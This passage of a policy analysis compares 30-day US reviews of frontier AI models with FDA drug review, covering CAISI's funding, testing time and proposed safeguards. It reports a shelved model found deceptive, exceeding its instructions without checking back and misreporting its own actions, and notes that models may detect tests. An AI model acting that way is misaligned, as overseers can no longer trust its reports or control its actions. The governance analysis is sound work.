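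Johnson was objecting to a moratorium, which is very different from a release review. Lifland and colleagues describe ways to slow development. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies might have to use all their computing power to serve users. Another would reserve at least 70% of computing power for outside users and 25% for safety research that companies publish, leaving no more than 5% for building more capable models. A third would stop companies from using models less than about nine months old for AI research.

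Each of these options is designed to hold back the next model and would do so. A 30-day release review, by contrast, doesn't limit the computing power used for training. Even if Johnson is right that a moratorium would hand the lead to China, that is no reason to oppose the review. But if a review doesn't slow development, it gives society little extra time to prepare for more capable AI, and its value depends on the dangers it finds in each model.

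On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. In December, the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a fifteenth of the six weeks. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors have not stopped. The estimate suggests that a company can delay one model by six weeks while slowing the country's progress by much less. A delay for every American developer would have a larger effect, so the estimate doesn't directly apply to a national pause.

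## What the drug evidence predicts for AI review

If a month of review costs little of the American lead, it matters more whether a hurried review would miss anything, and the longest record on that question comes from drugs. To argue from that record that rivalry with China will make AI more dangerous, one needs four premises:

1. Rivalry between countries shortens the time for review.
2. Reviewers with less time do a worse review.
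3. A worse review lets through harm that a better one would have prevented.
4. That harm is greater than the cost of the delay.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the whole argument only a 41% chance.

### Testing the premises

The drug record can't show that rivalry shortens reviews, because the FDA's deadlines came from a domestic bargain. The best evidence that it does is the cut in the American review window for AI models from 90 days to 30. Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, attributes the 30-day limit to the reasoning that a longer one might slow American innovation. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks. "Competitive dynamics", in which companies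 or states race each other and release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity. But this category combines commercial and national rivalry, so the rating doesn't show how much each contributes.

The drug studies are most useful for judging whether less time makes a review worse. They make it likely that haste caused some of the extra problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, although drugs that are harder to review also tend to take longer. In an AI review, computers can do more of the work, such as putting thousands of questions to a model overnight, and a shorter window hardly affects that. Other work needs people. The Institute for Progress (IFP) describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning and experimenting with the software around it to bring out its full abilities. Hurried reviewers will probably skip this kind of work, as the FDA's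 reviewers seem to have skipped some advisory committees.

A worse AI review doesn't necessarily lead to more harm. The developer's own tests may catch a flaw that government testers miss, and a flaw that government testers find may still reach users because the testers can't require a fix. The FDA decides whether a company can sell a drug, so its mistakes have a more direct effect. Under current American rules, the link between bad review and harm is therefore weaker for AI than for drugs. It would become stronger if AI reviewers could block a release.

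PDUFA probably did more good than harm, so we can't assume that slower review always does less harm than faster review. But a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, while a dangerous model can harm people who have never used it. The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

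Suppose that reviews could remove all of that risk and that companies released 24 frontier models a year, or 120 in five years. Each review would then remove about 0.14 percentage points of risk. If the catastrophe cost $100 billion, that reduction would justify a delay costing up to about $140 million per model. If it killed a million people and we value each life at $10 million, the limit would be about $14 billion. Real reviews would remove only part of the risk, and the 16.6% is a summary of opinions. Still, the calculation shows that the case for delay depends mostly on the deadliest outcomes, and the drug record provides no evidence about those.

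### How AI review differs from drug review

What a government can do after a mistake depends largely on whether a company hosts a model on its own computers or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once the weights are published, anyone can download them and run the model without the company.

| Feature | American drug review | American review of frontier models |
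|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | FDA must approve a drug before sale | None under the June 2026 order, though officials have used export controls |
| Standard file of evidence | Clinical trials, manufacturing data and a draft label | No agreed set of tests |
| If the reviewer is late | Drug stays off the market, and the agency risks fees and embarrassment | Developer can release the model |
| Number of reviewers | About 2,300 in 2002 | Roughly 30 staff at CAISI |
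| Monitoring after release | Doctors and patients report reactions | Developers can watch hosted models, but not copies that others run |
| Undoing a release | Withdrawal stops new sales | Company can switch off a hosted model, but nobody can recall published weights |

A deadline weakens review differently when the reviewer has the power to refuse approval. An FDA reviewer who runs out of time has to approve the drug, refuse it or miss the goal, so approvals pile up just before the deadline. An AI reviewer who runs out of time doesn't have to approve or refuse anything, and the developer releases the model with tests unfinished. We shouldn't expect a surge of approvals in AI review, and the absence of one wouldn't show that reviewers had enough time.

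OpenAI has proposed putting a similar default into law. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines the company's June 2026 blueprint, which would make CAISI's evaluation of the most capable models mandatory but would not let CAISI block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the review would then be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Anthropic has proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed testing.

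AI reviewers also have to do more of their preparation during the review than drug reviewers do. A drug company submits results from years of trials, and the FDA can refuse an application that lacks them. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or how far AI has begun to improve itself, and that OpenAI's blueprint never defines "severe risk". Time pressure could therefore do more damage in AI review than in drug review. IFP is more optimistic and expects that once CAISI has built a set of tests, many could run for years without major updates. That may be true of simple question sets, but it is harder to believe of tests for deception, now that models often treat their situation as a possible test.

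Hosted models are easier to fix after a mistake than drugs are. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and bring it back with a new filter, but a drug can't be removed from a patient who has already taken it. Published weights are harder to fix than either, because a flaw remains in every copy. It would make sense to allow more time for review before a company publishes weights than before it offers the same model through its own website.

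### CAISI's money and staff

PDUFA paired its deadlines with money for reviewers. The June 2026 order set a time limit for AI review, but a president can't appropriate money by executive order.

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because they count different things. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. IFP adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, for a total of $15 million. Rasser counts about $30 million in total since 2024 and puts the staff at roughly 30. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so 30 of them would use up the whole appropriation, leaving nothing for computing power.

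CAISI did 40 or more evaluations between its first agreements in August 2024 and May 2026, or about two a month. If it had 30 staff throughout and they did nothing else, each evaluation took at most 16 months of one person's work, which is a respectable amount. But companies had recently been releasing models at the same rate, so CAISI would have had little time left for Chinese models, new tests or checking a developer's fixes.

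CAISI may get more money. The president's 2027 budget requested $27 million, close to the $26 million that IFP estimates for a minimal version of the centre. IFP thinks CAISI would need at least $84 million to do everything the administration has asked it to do. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew exactly how much CAISI needed.

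Money may not be enough to attract good testers. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the highest federal salaries at around $250,000, while the median software engineer in the industry earns more than $500,000. Recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. ABC News reports that the head of NIST has to double as CAISI's acting director. CAISI still does some of its work in public. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift. Publishing a method is useful, but it doesn't tell outsiders how CAISI applied it to a particular model.

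### How long testers have had

The most direct evidence that AI testing has become shorter is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. People familiar with the matter said that testers had six months to test GPT-4, released in 2023, while some testers of the o3 model had less than a week. One person who tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. If that is right, a one-week test would have missed them. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

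Outside testers have made similar complaints on the record. METR wrote that it had tested o3 for a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. Together with the short tests of Claude models described earlier, these accounts are good evidence that testing has sometimes been too short. But they offer little evidence that competition with China was the cause, because the Financial Times described pressure from American competitors such as Google, Meta and xAI.

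Contrary to what these reports would suggest, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. It had planned to release the model in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company found what it considered high levels of deception, and that the model went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than the previous version on one evaluation of whether it stayed within its authorised limits and another of whether it reported its own actions properly.

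Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes OpenAI as releasing models "at breakneck speed" when it cancelled this one. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. So a company under heavy competitive pressure can still act on a bad test result. This refutes the strongest version of the worry, that a developer in a race will release whatever it has.

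This case doesn't refute the weaker version. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it lost less by waiting than a company with nothing new to sell would have. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work also annoys paying customers, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hold it back. The company would have had less commercial reason to hold back a model that could help someone grow a pathogen. The case also shows only how OpenAI responded to a flaw that testers found, not how many more flaws a longer test would have found.

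### Where speed pressure would show first

The drug record and the reports about testing time suggest some predictions for American review over the next two years, if CAISI's staff doesn't grow much. The percentages below are rough judgements.

| Measure | Prediction under speed pressure | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Reviewers drop slow tests, such as uplift studies with human volunteers | 75% | They run these tests as often in busy months as in quiet ones |
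| Time | Actual testing time falls while the 30-day limit stays | 70% | Median testing time holds steady as the number of models rises |
| Access | Reviewers less often get to check the final version after a fix | 65% | They check nearly every fix before release |
| Independence | Reviewers rely more on developers' own results | 60% | The share of findings from reviewers' own tests doesn't fall |
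| Openness | Reports become shorter or later | 50% | CAISI publishes full reports soon after each release |
| Power to act | Officials delay fewer models when a Chinese rival is close behind | 35% | Delays are as common after strong Chinese releases as before them |

Competition would narrow the scope of AI safety reviews first, because reviewers can cut scope without anyone's approval. They can skip a slow test to finish on time, and a notice that the review took place won't reveal the omission. The closest precedent is the FDA reviewing drugs without convening advisory committees.

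The prediction about openness has at best an even chance of being right. CAISI has already stopped publishing its test reports, for reasons that seem to have little to do with speed, and the new Congress may demand the reports. The prediction about power is the weakest, because the government restricted two companies' models in June while its officials constantly talked about the race.

Even if most of these predictions came true, they would show only that reviewers were in a hurry. To attribute the hurry to foreign rivalry, researchers would have to compare reviews that followed a strong Chinese release with reviews that followed a strong release by an American competitor. If both kinds became equally short, commercial competition would be the simpler explanation. The comparison requires only a few facts about each model: when reviewers got access, when they stopped testing, which tests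 they ran and when the company released it. A government could publish these facts without revealing any test questions.

### Safeguards for a review under time pressure

More money for staff is the safeguard best supported by the drug record, because PDUFA's extra reviewers accounted for some of the faster approvals. Rasser proposes a permanent agency, built on CAISI, that would carry out 30-day reviews. Congress would fund it with $100 million a year, rather than industry fees, so that it wouldn't depend on the companies it reviews. But Congress could cut the money in any year, perhaps just after the agency had delayed a popular model. Extra staff also can't shorten every test, such as a study that needs volunteers to spend three weeks in a laboratory.

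Stopping the clock when evidence is missing would help with those cases. If a developer replaces the model with a new version on day 20 of a 30-day review, reviewers have only ten days with the version that people will use. They would have longer if the clock had stopped until they received it. The FDA's three-month extension for major amendments serves the same purpose. Khan suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI misses its deadline, instead of automatic permission to release. However, an agency could keep requesting documents and make a 30-day review open-ended. Allowing only one extension per model, with written reasons, would prevent most of this.

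Staged release gives reviewers more time without keeping the model from everyone. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, wants the defenders of critical infrastructure to get new models first, and GPT-5.6's two-week preview worked similarly. But a small group of friendly partners won't attack a model as inventively as criminals will, so an uneventful preview is weak evidence of safety. Staged release also gives an advantage to whoever gets early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June order for having no public criteria for these "trusted partners" and proposes that NIST publish some.

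Powers to act after a release matter because even a careful review will miss things. When someone reports an acute threat, Rasser would have the agency check the claim within 72 hours and, if necessary, issue a temporary order, with a full written decision within 30 days. The response could range from a patch to restricted access, so officials wouldn't have to choose between doing nothing and shutting a model down. Rasser argues that three days is enough because the agency would only be checking one reported weakness against results from the earlier review, not reviewing the whole model again. This is convincing if the earlier review was thorough, but a rushed one would leave the agency with little to compare. These powers also do almost nothing about weights that people have already downloaded.

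The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, so that the NSA does not both set the cyber test and judge the results. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from developers. The federation concedes that another assessor adds time and cost, though it considers the cost manageable. However, the centres depend on the Defense Department, so they would not be independent of a government that wanted to move faster.

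Private auditors have the opposite weakness. Under the FRONTIER Act, a proposed bill, the government would license private organisations to check developers' safety procedures. Sexton warns that these organisations could approve procedures without proper scrutiny, because the developers would pay them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, so that no developer could choose a lenient one. The plan's main weakness is that the fees funding it would be opt-in, so a company that expected a bad audit could stay out. Khan questions whether private auditors are needed, since there are only about five leading developers, few enough for government testers to handle directly.

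The White House may prefer a looser arrangement. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the director of national intelligence may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could work quickly and would understand the technology. But its members would all gain from shorter reviews, so it would be a poor defence against pressure to speed them up.

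Recognizing allies' reviews could save time without reducing the amount of testing. Rasser suggests starting with the ten governments in an existing network of testing bodies. These governments would accept one another's security evaluations before trying to agree on common standards. He admits that allies may be reluctant to join a US-led system because they see US export controls as unpredictable and increasingly as a weapon.

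Another risk is that countries relying on one review will inherit its mistakes, as happened when other countries largely relied on the American review of the Boeing 737 MAX. Allies could reduce this risk by dividing the work. Britain could test for biological dangers, for example, while the United States tests cyber abilities. Each would still need enough access to repeat the other's most important tests, and after Anthropic's September launch, Britain's testers can't count on that access.
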